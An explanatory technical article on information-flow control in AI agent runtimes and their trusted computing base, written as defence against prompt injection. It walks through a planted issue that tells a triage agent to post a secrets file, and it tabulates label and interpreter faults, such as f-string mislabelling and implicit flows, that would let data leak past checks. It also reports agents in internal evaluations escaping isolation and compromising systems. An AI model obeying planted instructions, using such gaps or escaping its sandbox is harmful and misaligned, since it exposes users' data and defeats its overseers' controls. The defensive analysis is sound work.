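# The trusted computing base of label-enforcing agent runtimes

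## How an agent runtime enforces labels

A label-enforcing agent runtime is software that sits between a language model and its tools and controls which tool calls go ahead. It labels every piece of data with who could have influenced it and who may read it, and checks those labels before each action. The technique, information-flow control (IFC), goes back to work on ordinary programs in the 1970s. Since 2025, several research groups have applied it to AI agents to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data.

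Enforcing labels in the runtime is attractive because the language model does not have to recognise an attack. The security guarantee still depends on the code that carries the labels, the tools, and the labels people assigned to the tools' outputs. These are part of the system's trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components whose failure can break the guarantee.

### Agents, tools and injected instructions

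A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds descriptions of external functions, called tools, to the prompt. The model can then answer in prose or make a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. The surrounding application runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this cycle until the model gives a final answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) bases its formal model on this cycle, known as the agent loop.

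The conversation history records which messages came from the developer, the user, the model and the tools, but the application flattens it into a single string before each query. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the weakness to this step, because trusted and untrusted text then share one stream and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part and ignore them in another. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, an email or a document and waits for a tool to fetch it.

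Training reduces the success rate of prompt injection but does not eliminate it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models of the time. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Even a 0.5% failure rate, which would be fine for many purposes, is poor against an attacker who can keep trying, which is why Willison considers even 99% detection a failing grade in security.

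Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). A tool server is a program that offers tools or data over this protocol. The agent's application connects to it as a client and sends requests that name a tool and its arguments. Third parties often write the server, and often run it too. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

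### The issue triage agent

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses a small agent with four tools as an example. The agent handles issues (bug reports and requests) for a software project on GitHub. It reads and classifies them, posts follow-up comments, and can fix obvious typos in the code.

| Tool | Effect | Label on what it returns | Condition for running |
|---|---|---|---|
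| `read_issue` | fetches an issue | untrusted; public or private, like the repository | none |
| `read_file` | fetches a file from the repository | trusted, private | none |
| `write_file` | changes a file | – | nothing untrusted in the context |
| `post_comment` | publishes a comment on an issue | – | nothing private in the context |

The first two tools are sources, through which data enters the agent. The other two are sinks, through which data leaves or has an effect. The condition on each sink is called its sink rule. Anyone can open an issue on a public project, so `read_issue` routinely passes text from strangers to the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a demonstration in which a malicious issue in a public repository led a coding assistant to copy data out of a private one.

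### Labels and the join

A label has two halves. Integrity records who could have influenced the data, and in the simplest case it is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality records who may read the data, and in the simplest case it is either public (L, for low) or private (H, for high). The runtime orders these values by how much they restrict:

$$T \sqsubseteq U, \qquad L \sqsubseteq H$$

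The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, and public data may go anywhere private data may go, but not the reverse.

Pairing the two halves gives four labels, ordered in a diamond. (T, L), trusted and public, is at the bottom and restricts nothing. (U, H), untrusted and private, is at the top. (U, L) and (T, H) are between them, and neither is stricter than the other. An ordered set in which any two labels have a least label above them both is called a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) represents the same four labels as sets of warnings: none, "untrusted", "secret", or both.

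That notation makes the join easy to see. The join, written $\sqcup$, is the rule that data made from several inputs gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. In terms of warnings, the result collects every warning that any input carried. The case to remember is this one:

$$(U, L) \sqcup (T, H) = (U, H)$$

A stranger's public bug report and a project's private file are each fairly harmless on their own. If a model reads both, any text it then writes is both untrusted and private, which is the combination an attacker needs to steal private data.

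Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for an office, where the question is usually which colleagues may see a document. A finer label lists the permitted readers, and the join is then the intersection of the lists. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, which gives her message the readers {Alex, Priya}. Marco is curious about the figures and has no clearance to see them yet; his message has the readers {Alex, Marco}. A reply that the agent drafts after reading both gets

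$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

and the runtime will not send it to Marco on its own authority. Nobody attacked anything here. The same rule that stops a thief also stops an ordinary indiscretion. Had Priya copied Marco in on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out.

Integrity labels can also be finer-grained, listing everyone who could have written to the data. The join of these labels is their union, because anyone who influenced any input may have influenced the result.

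### The enforcement loop

The runtime does three things with these labels: it attaches them when data enters, carries them along, and checks them before each tool call.

**Labelling on entry.** The system prompt and the user's request normally start out trusted and public. Everything else gets its label when a tool returns it. The tool's author usually supplies the label, and results without one get a default. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, a label can be attached to any node of a structured result and covers everything beneath that node. For example, a mail tool could mark a message's date as trusted and its body as untrusted. If the tool is on an MCP server, the labels can be sent in the metadata field that the protocol provides on calls and results. GitHub's MCP server can optionally do this. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from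 private repositories as private and trusted.

**Propagation.** When a tool runs, the runtime labels its result with the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. It gives the same label to whatever the tool writes. The runtime therefore has to know what each tool reads and writes, which is part of the tool contract.

Labels are harder to track through a language model, because nobody can say precisely which words of a prompt influenced which words of the answer. The usual solution is to label the model's output with the join of the labels on everything in its context. Costa and colleagues call this sound but possibly too conservative. In a plain agent loop, the context's label can only become more restrictive, so once a stranger's email enters the conversation, every later decision in that conversation counts as untrusted.

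**The check.** Before a tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels on the proposed call with the sink rule. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, find that two rules cover most practical cases:

- *Trusted action*: the call may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context, and any argument that matters (the recipient of a payment, say) is trusted as well.
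- *Permitted flow*: a call that sends data $d$ to recipients $R$ may run only if every recipient is among the permitted readers of $d$, so $R \subseteq \text{readers}(d)$.

Permitted flow limits what a successful injection can achieve, but does not prevent one. The attacker may still steer the agent but cannot get it to send data to unauthorized recipients. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either rule. They reason that if no untrusted text was present when the model chose to share something, the user presumably wanted it shared. If a call fails the check, the runtime blocks it or asks a human to approve it.

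The components that propagate and check labels together act as a reference monitor, a component that checks every security-relevant action and that nothing can bypass or alter.

### An attack that fails

Suppose an attacker opens an issue that looks like a routine build failure. Below the error message, they add a fake system notice telling the agent to read the project's file of passwords and keys and post the contents as a reply. Microsoft's documentation describes the agent's run step by step.

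1. The agent calls `read_issue`. The bug report and the planted paragraph arrive in one result, so both get the label (untrusted, public). The context now has that label as well.
2. The model reads the issue, planted paragraph included. Assume the worst, that it takes the paragraph for a real instruction.
3. It calls `read_file` on the secrets file. This call goes ahead, because reading does no harm in itself. The contents come back as (trusted, private), and the context moves up to (untrusted, private).
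4. It calls `post_comment` with the secrets in the body. The tool's rule admits only public contexts, so the runtime blocks the call before it executes, or shows the user a request for approval that names the tool and the offending label.

If the planted text had asked for a change to a build script instead, the model would have called `write_file`, and the runtime would have blocked the call because of the untrusted half of the context label. In both cases, the model had already followed the planted text when the runtime blocked the call.

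Microsoft's post at one point describes `post_comment` as blocked whenever untrusted content is in scope, but the rule declared for it in the code covers only confidentiality. Under that rule, an injected instruction could still produce a misleading public comment, as long as the comment drew only on public material. This is a policy choice, and probably the right one, because a triage agent that could never reply to strangers would not be much use.

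### The quarantined model

The ratchet makes the plain version of this scheme inconvenient. Once the triage agent has read a single public issue, it cannot fix a typo for the rest of the run, even if the user asked it to. Both main designs address this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner model, the language model that decides which tools to call.

Willison proposed in 2023 that a second language model with no tools, the quarantined model, should read the text. It receives a question and some untrusted data and returns a value. If hostile text causes it to write a tool call, the output is only a string, and nothing executes it. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across many requests, has a typical set-up. Its quarantined model gets fixed instructions and one object that holds the objective and the inputs. The model has no memory of the wider plan, and the programming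 interface forces its reply into a schema that the planner chose beforehand.

A schema that requires the quarantined model to return an email address does not ensure that the address is the right one. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in his original proposal. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the planner model has seen nothing hostile and has picked the right tool. Isolating the planner therefore protects the choice of actions, but the values passed to those actions still need labels.

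### CaMeL: a plan written in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the planner model write a complete program before any tool runs. The planner receives the user's request but no tool output. It writes in a restricted form of Python. For the triage agent, a plan in this style might look as follows.

```python
issue = read_issue("our/repo", 42)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this bug report", issue)
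post_comment("our/repo", 42, summary)
```

A custom interpreter then executes the program one syntax-tree node at a time and makes the tool calls itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which adds a check of the whole plan before execution, describes how the interpreter gives every value a set of capabilities. These serve as labels, recording the value's sources and permitted readers. `summary` derives from `issue`, so the stranger can influence it too. The sink rules are Python functions that receive the tool, the arguments and their capabilities at the moment of each call and return allow or deny.

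Under this plan, the malicious issue cannot trigger a file read, because the program contains no call to `read_file` and the planted paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot add one. The attacker can at most distort the summary. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same distinction. Fixing the plan in advance prevents hostile data from introducing new actions, but protection against tampered values comes from capabilities and from policies, which somebody has to write.

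This design makes the agent less flexible. The program may contain branches and loops, but the planner cannot revise the plan based on what a tool returns. A request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is hard to plan this way because the tasks determine which tools the agent will need.

### FIDES: middleware around the loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner model picks one tool call at a time. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a version of FIDES as an experimental feature. In this version, labels are handled by middleware, code that runs before and after every tool call. It applies the sink rules before the call, then reads the labels on the result and updates the context's label.

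FIDES keeps the context's label from rising by hiding data from the planner model. When a tool returns a result, the planner code compares the label of each piece with the context's current label. If a piece would raise that label, the code stores it outside the conversation and puts a variable name in its place. The model receives the rest of the result as usual. It can still pass the hidden text to another tool by naming the variable, and the runtime then substitutes the real contents along with their original label.

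The call and its arguments can now carry different labels, so rules can be more specific. For example, a rule for sending messages can require a trusted context and a trusted recipient but allow the message body to come from a web search.

When the planner model needs the contents of a variable, it can query the quarantined model, which returns its answer as a new untrusted variable, or it can inspect the variable directly. Direct inspection adds the raw text to the context and raises the context's label, so the agent can no longer use sinks that require a lower one. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference from CaMeL is that a FIDES agent can let its plan depend on what it reads, in exchange for losing some later actions. The agent can therefore work through the to-do list, although each consequential task on it may need a human's approval.

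Hiding is on by default in Microsoft's version, but it was switched off in the run traced above to show the sink rules working alone. With hiding on, the malicious issue never reaches the planner model unless the agent inspects it, and the sink rules still apply.

### What the attacker controls

CaMeL and FIDES assume roughly the same adversary. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages and the agent's configuration, which includes the models, the system messages and the tool descriptions. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a comment appearing on a public page. Kolluri and colleagues give a single set of assumptions for both designs and also trust the tool implementations. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL also treats the output of some tools, but not all, as trusted. The formal model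 of FIDES excludes side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

Trusting the planner model is a limited assumption here. CaMeL's planner never reads the attacker's text. The FIDES planner may read it and go wrong, but the middleware checks its calls regardless. The assumption rules out a model that the attacker built or altered. It does not cover the model's own mistakes, because a model can misread its user even when its context contains only trusted text, and a rule that requires only a trusted context will allow the mistaken call.

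For the triage agent, the attacker can open an issue containing any text and read whatever the agent posts in reply, but cannot change the code of `read_issue`, the label it puts on the issue, or the middleware that reads the label.

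## What a trusted computing base is and what it contains here

The triage agent's middleware, tools and labels all belong to its trusted computing base. The concept grew out of a problem the US Air Force had in the early 1970s, and the requirements written then apply almost unchanged to agent runtimes.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives an expert panel's advice on how to do this safely. The panel worried more about legitimate users who write hostile programs than about outsiders, because those users already have access and can search the operating system for flaws. It recommended basing the design on the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's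 user is allowed to do.

The hardware and software that implement the monitor have to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with them.
- They always run. If the designers exempt some programs from checking, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- They are small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In the second volume of the study, Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

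The panel demanded smallness because it had a low opinion of testing by attack. Every known team that had tried to break into a system had succeeded, and the panel pointed out that even a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was secure.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off. The hardware check therefore did not always run. GCOS III could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Similarly, in an agent runtime, any tool that can act without passing the middleware's check becomes part of the trusted computing base, along with all its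 code.

### The trusted computing base

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, turned these ideas into a rating scheme for commercial computers. It defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The term was deliberately broad, so that evaluators could also rate systems without a small, purpose-built security core. In such a system the TCB might be the whole system or a filter placed in front of existing software.

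Middleware around an agent loop resembles that filter, and the Department of Defense was wary of such arrangements. When designers add enforcement to a system instead of building it in, the TCB tends to spread over much of the system, and testing is then the best evidence available. The criteria put such systems in the lower classes.

The Orange Book's definition adds that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. The label on an issue and the sink rule on a tool are such parameters. A wrong label can break the guarantee as thoroughly as wrong code, so it makes sense to include labels and rules in the TCB. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) does this, listing an agent's TCB as the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, plus the labels and the machinery that carries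 them if the system uses information-flow control.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as opposed to a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. In the paper's example, a system may have to search databases and contact distant servers to find evidence that a request is legitimate, but a very simple algorithm can check that evidence. Only that algorithm, the encryption and the keys have to be in the TCB. Similarly, in a label-enforcing runtime, a language model works out what to do, and a simple comparison of labels determines whether the resulting call may run.

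According to Lampson and colleagues, a failure outside the TCB may cause the system to refuse access that it should have granted, but must not cause it to grant access that it should have refused. By that standard, a faulty planner model that leaves every bug report unanswered is a nuisance but not a security failure.

In this context, a component is trusted if the guarantee fails when the component fails, and trustworthy if there is good reason to expect that it won't fail. A project that supplies `read_issue` becomes trusted as soon as the runtime relies on the tool's labels, regardless of who wrote it. Review, testing and proof can make a trusted component more trustworthy, but making it less trusted requires a redesign that removes the dependence.

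*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally excludes tools from the TCB, except for tool components that enforcement requires. In a label-enforcing runtime, that exception covers a lot of code, because the runtime relies on each tool's labels and declared reads and writes without checking them. For the triage agent, the TCB therefore includes the operating system, the middleware, the code of all four tools, their labels and contracts, the sink rules, and every person or program that can relax a label.

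### The security argument in six premises

The case for a label-enforcing runtime rests on these premises:

1. Every consequential action passes the check, and nothing can tamper with the check.
2. The labels that the runtime carries never understate what data depends on.
3. Tools do only what their contracts say.
4. The labels on data from sources are right, or too strict.
5. The sink rules express the policy that people intended.
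6. Every relaxation of a label is deliberate and safe.

The conclusion is that untrusted data cannot steer protected actions and private data cannot reach unauthorised readers.

Together, the six premises imply that a private file cannot reach an unauthorised reader. Suppose one did. Tools do only what their contracts say, so the contents must have left through a declared sink, and the call to that sink must have passed the check. The file had a private label when it entered, and the runtime never dropped that label. If nobody had relaxed the label, the check would have compared it with a rule written to refuse private data and blocked the call. If somebody had relaxed it, they would have done so deliberately and safely, so the reader would have been authorised. The argument for integrity also uses all six premises and runs the same way, with an attacker's text in place of the private file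 and a protected action in place of the reader.

Anderson's requirements that the monitor always run and resist tampering make up the first premise. The other five are needed because the monitor decides by labels, and labels have to come from somewhere. Costa and colleagues write the join for the result of a call to a tool $f$ as

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \sqcup \bigsqcup_i \ell_i \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x)$$

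Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call the tool, $\ell_i$ is the label on its $i$-th argument, $R(f)$ is the set of stored items that the tool may read, and $\tau(x)$ is the label on item $x$. The runtime computes the join, but $R(f)$ comes from the tool's contract. If the contract leaves out a database that the tool reads, the runtime can apply the formula correctly and still produce a label that is too permissive.

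The source labels may be too strict but never too permissive. A label that is too strict causes blocked calls and extra approval requests, which is the harmless kind of failure that Lampson and colleagues describe. Somebody then has to relax the label, so the argument also needs a premise about relaxations. In Prudentia, a planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, the agent can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. For an email containing ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but a careless endorsement lets an attacker's text direct all ten tasks.

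The word "reach" in the conclusion also needs a qualification. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data. Fix a sequence of steps that the agent can take, and let $g$ be the combined effect of those steps on stored data. For any two starting states $d_1$ and $d_2$,

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means that two states agree on all public data. In words, if the states differ only in their secrets, the same steps leave the same public data behind. Because the definition holds the steps fixed, it does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps. Someone who noticed that the agent fetched a second public issue just after reading a private file could guess that the file had prompted it.

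Noninterference, a stronger property, would rule out that inference as well. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call that might write to a public place after any call that might read a secret. A triage agent that had read private files could then no longer answer the public.

### One fault at a time

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone can defeat the whole guarantee. Each row of the table shows the triage agent handling a malicious issue when one premise fails and the other five hold. As before, we assume that the model follows the planted text.

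| Broken premise | Fault | Label at the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the check | a general command-line tool runs outside the middleware | no check takes place | the agent changes a build script for the attacker |
| Carried labels never understate | the runtime condenses a long conversation and gives the summary a fresh label | (trusted, public) | `post_comment` publishes the secrets file |
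| Tools keep to their contracts | `read_file` also contacts outside servers, which its contract omits | `read_file` has no sink rule | private data leaves inside a request |
| Source labels are right | `read_issue` marks every issue in the company's own project as trusted | (trusted, public) | `write_file` changes the build script; the secrets stay blocked |
| Sink rules express the policy | somebody registers `post_comment` without its condition | (untrusted, private), which is correct | `post_comment` publishes the secrets file |
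| Relaxations are safe | a filter removes keys in known formats and marks the rest public; one key has another format | (untrusted, public) | `post_comment` publishes the remaining key |

If one premise fails, the others do not compensate for it, because the check uses only the label and does not examine the issue's text for hostile content. When `read_issue` attaches the wrong label, the runtime can propagate that label correctly and apply a correct rule, and the rule will still allow the call. In the rows with a fresh summary label, a mislabelled issue and an incomplete filter, the check receives a label that a benign run could also have produced, so a log of the checks would show nothing unusual.

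The mislabelled issue does no harm in a run where the agent has also read a web page correctly labelled untrusted, because the join makes the whole context untrusted. Testers can therefore miss the error until an attacker finds a run without the web page.

The sink rule determines how far one half of the label can protect against an error in the other. In the row with the mislabelled issue, the secrets stay blocked because the rule on `post_comment` checks only confidentiality. Under Kolluri and colleagues' either-or policy for tools that send data out, the same integrity error would also release the secrets, because the context would count as trusted. Costa and colleagues also describe requiring both a trusted action and a permitted flow. This would restrict the agent more, but an attacker would need an error in each half of the label.

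A hypothetical example shows how much this differs from a layered defence. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure of each of the six premises and the doubts are independent. The chance that all six hold is $0.95^6$, or about 74%. With six independent barriers, each with a 5% chance of failing, an attacker would need all six to fail, which has a chance of about one in 64 million. The 74% figure is optimistic, because the premises about contracts and labels must each hold for every tool the agent uses.

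In every row of the table, the attacker still has to persuade the model. The model's resistance makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the labels were meant to make that kind of protection unnecessary.

Similar faults have occurred in products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents and finds a failure to control information flow in all of them. Three also involved actions that escaped a check, and two involved tampering with a part that should have been protected. In one case, text from an untrusted document or website could enter the stored memories of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which presumably treated them as the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. In label terms, the data lost its untrusted label when it was stored. In another case, the coding assistant Claude Code asked for approval before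 running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a network diagnostic that could also do so. The fix for such a fault is to treat the command as a sink.

### Declared trust assumptions in four systems

Designers of agent systems usually publish a list of what they trust. FIDES and Prudentia come from overlapping teams at Microsoft. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that checks a tool call before it runs and the result before the model receives it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, documented in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, runs agents on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service.

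| System | Declared as trusted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | user messages, models, system messages, tool descriptions | the code of the tools; leaks through the choice of steps; side channels |
| Prudentia | user, planner model, tool implementations | whether labels and policies are correct, which the guarantee presupposes |
| APPA | monitor, deployment settings, tool contracts, approving authorities, registered sanitizers and other data transformations | malformed external tools; covert timing channels |
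| GitHub Agentic Workflows | hardware, kernel, container runtime, three privileged containers, configuration, compiler | side channels and covert channels |

The first three lists differ most visibly in how they treat tools. Costa and colleagues list the tool descriptions but not the tool code, although their labelling formula is sound only if the code reads nothing outside $R(f)$. Kolluri and colleagues list the tool implementations. Kravchenko and colleagues trust the tool contracts and exclude malformed external tools from their formal scope. All three designs depend on tools meeting their contracts, so an operator who installs a faulty tool is equally exposed whether the designers recorded that dependence as an assumption or as an exclusion.

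APPA's second check reduces the exposure somewhat. If a result is more sensitive than the contract declared, the engine can catch this before the result enters the context, but the tool has already acted by then. A result without a label counts as unknown, and a later check that needs the label fails unless a registered component supplies one.

The designers appear to disagree about whether to trust the language model. Costa and colleagues list it as trusted, as do Kolluri and colleagues, while Kravchenko and colleagues assume that it may propose any call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as a potential attacker of the TCB, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use. The paper cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure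 and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The sink rules determine whether the guarantee depends on the planner model. If a tool that sends data out must always satisfy the permitted-flow rule, the planner cannot leak private data however badly it behaves. Under the either-or policy, a planner that has read nothing untrusted can still pick the wrong recipient, so Kolluri and colleagues are right to list the planner as trusted.

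A language model can also enter the TCB as a judge of blocked calls. When APPA blocks a call, a registered authority may approve it, and that authority can be a fixed rule, a human reviewer or a second model. Kravchenko and colleagues limit the damage a mistaken judge can do. Each approval covers one exact call, and no authority can approve anything beyond the mandate the operator gave it in advance. Within that mandate, though, the guarantee depends on the judge deciding correctly.

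None of these three lists includes the operating system. GitHub's list starts with it, because GitHub assumes that an attacker may take complete control of the agent's container and run arbitrary code in it. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in a GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain by default, so a hijacked agent could read every other component's credentials. GitHub's architecture separates the components into three layers.

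The lowest layer, which GitHub calls the substrate, isolates components from each other. It consists of a virtual machine with its hardware, kernel and container runtime, plus three privileged containers. The first is a firewall that controls the agent's network access and launches the agent. The second is a proxy that passes requests to the language model, so that the agent never holds the model's access token. The third is a gateway that starts each tool server in its own container and holds the servers' credentials.

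Above the substrate, a configuration layer determines which components exist, how they connect and which tokens each one receives. The top layer divides the work into stages. The agent runs with read-only permissions, and its proposed changes, such as a comment from the triage agent, stay in a buffer until it exits. Filters then restrict the kinds and number of changes (to three pull requests, for example) and remove secrets. A separate job runs the same AI engine as the agent, with instructions to look for threats in the buffered output. A later job with write permission applies the changes only if no threats are found.

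Each layer limits the damage from failures in the layers above it, but not from failures in the layers below. For example, a hijacked agent cannot write anything directly, but a flaw in the container runtime may undo the protections of every layer above it. GitHub also acknowledges that a mistaken or overly permissive configuration can cause a violation even when every component works as designed, as a wrong sink rule can.

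GitHub's protection comes mainly from isolation and staged writes, but its gateway also filters by integrity. It can withhold content from the agent based on who wrote it and whether anyone has approved or merged it. On public repositories, the default threshold admits only content from owners, members and collaborators, unless a trusted reviewer promotes an item. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers needs a lower threshold. If the operator lowers it, the staged writes have to contain whatever the strangers' text leads the agent to do.

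Unlike Prudentia, GitHub treats the tool servers themselves as untrusted code. Isolation stops a compromised server from reading another component's memory, but the server can still return false data through its permitted channel. An operator who ran FIDES inside GitHub's containers would therefore still have to trust the tools to label their results correctly, and would also have to trust the kernel, the container runtime and the three privileged containers.

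## Errors in how the interpreter carries labels

Even if every tool labels its results correctly, the runtime still has to carry those labels through later operations, such as building strings, branching, retrying after an error, and passing messages to other agents. The second premise of the security argument is that labels never become too permissive during these operations. Researchers have shown that this premise fails in CaMeL's interpreter and when several CaMeL agents work together.

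How much such a failure matters depends on what the labels are supposed to guarantee. The two usual candidates are noninterference and explicit secrecy.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference compares two runs of the same program. As before, $m_1 =_L m_2$ means that two starting memories agree on all public data. By the standard definition, which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues use in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), a program $c$ satisfies noninterference if

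$$m_1 =_L m_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{out}(c, m_1) = \text{out}(c, m_2)$$

whenever both runs finish. Here $\text{out}(c, m)$ is the sequence of outputs that an attacker can see.

Explicit secrecy, as defined earlier, holds the steps of a run fixed. The following program, in which `h` is secret and `l` is public, satisfies one of the two properties but not the other.

```
if h == 0: l = 1
else:      l = 2
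output(l)
```

Anyone who sees a 1 knows that `h` is zero, so the program violates noninterference. It still satisfies explicit secrecy, because each run only writes a constant into `l` and outputs it, and with those steps held fixed, the output does not depend on `h`. A leak through the choice of branch is called an implicit flow. Copying the secret directly, as in `l = h + 1`, is an explicit flow, and both properties forbid it here.

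Schoepe and colleagues show that neither noninterference nor explicit secrecy implies the other. For example, a program that outputs the secret `h` when `h` is zero and outputs 0 otherwise always prints 0, so it satisfies noninterference. Explicit secrecy rejects the program because, when `h` is zero, it runs the step "output `h`", which would print a different value for a different secret.

Both properties also have an integrity version, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". Noninterference then means that an attacker who changes untrusted data cannot change anything labelled trusted.

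Language models complicate the definition because the same prompt can produce different answers. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. Take two inputs to an agent that differ only in their secrets, and let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities that an observer sees outcome $q$. A run that the runtime blocks, or that never ends, has no outcome, so each set of probabilities may add up to less than one. The property requires a third set $\omega$, also adding up to at most one, such that for every $q$

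$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q).$$

In words, the two inputs could look identical if more of the runs finished. If all runs finish, $\mu$ and $\nu$ must be equal. Garby and colleagues first tried the more obvious definition, which compares only the runs that finish, and found it was wrong.

The theorem for LLMbda, a small language for agents, covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. A proof checker has verified the theorem. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues aim for explicit secrecy for one fixed agent loop, assuming that the language model is deterministic. They give full definitions and state that the loop enforces the property, but they do not print a complete proof.

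CaMeL is meant to provide more than explicit secrecy, because it raises labels inside branches that depend on a secret, but no one has proved how much it achieves. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work, and that the Python code is in effect the only definition of its labelling rules. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose replacing CaMeL's Python dialect with a minimal, formally specified language and proving noninterference for that language.

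Ordinary software security has the same divide. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld contrast heavyweight information-flow control, which has formal guarantees but little practical impact, with lightweight tracking of direct flows, which finds bugs but offers no formal assurance.

### Text built from untrusted pieces

A CaMeL plan for the triage agent might use a value from the quarantined model to build a file path:

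```python
path = f"docs/{page}.md"
```

The `f` marks a string with gaps for values. The planner wrote the fixed parts, so they are trusted. If `page` came from a stranger's issue, it is untrusted, and the join rule makes `path` untrusted too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter instead treats the formatted string as trusted. A sink rule that requires a trusted path would then allow one that an attacker had partly written.

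Garby and colleagues mention this flaw only in a footnote and do not say how often real plans trigger it. It may still be the most serious interpreter flaw for integrity, because inserting values into text is one of the most common things a plan does, and the flaw passes on the attacker's own words.

The repair is to apply the join to every piece of the string. LLMbda does this with a general rule for built-in operations:

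$$\ell_{\text{result}} = pc \sqcup \text{deepLabel}(V)$$

The function deepLabel collects every label inside the operand $V$, including those on the fields of nested records. The other term, $pc$, is the program-counter label, which tracks what the decision to run the current line depended on.

This rule makes labels less precise. A single untrusted word makes a whole report untrusted, and a record with one private field becomes entirely private when a program turns it into text. If that is too strict for some operation, the language's designers have to add a special rule, which they could get wrong. The general rule's advantage is that it fails closed, unlike CaMeL's string handling, which fails open. An operation that nobody thought about gets a label that is too strict.

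### The branch not taken

Fenton described a subtler problem in 1974, and Denning restated it in conventional code soon afterwards. This version follows Austin and Flanagan's *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009). The variable `x` is secret, and `y` and `z` start as public.

```
y = True
z = True
if x: y = False
if y: z = False
return z
```

Assume that the interpreter raises a variable's label to private whenever it assigns to that variable inside a branch that depends on private data.

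| Secret `x` | `y` after the first `if` | Final value of `z` | Final label of `z` |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true, public | false | public |
| true | false, private | true | public |

When `x` is false, the program skips the first assignment. `y` is still true and public, so the second `if` appears to depend only on public data, and `z` becomes false without a change of label. When `x` is true, `y` becomes false and private. The program then skips the second assignment, which would have made `z` private. In both cases, `z` ends up public and equal to the secret `x`.

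Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL. CaMeL blocks an email if a plan sends it directly inside a branch that tests an account balance, but the email goes out if the test result first passes through two variables in the pattern above.

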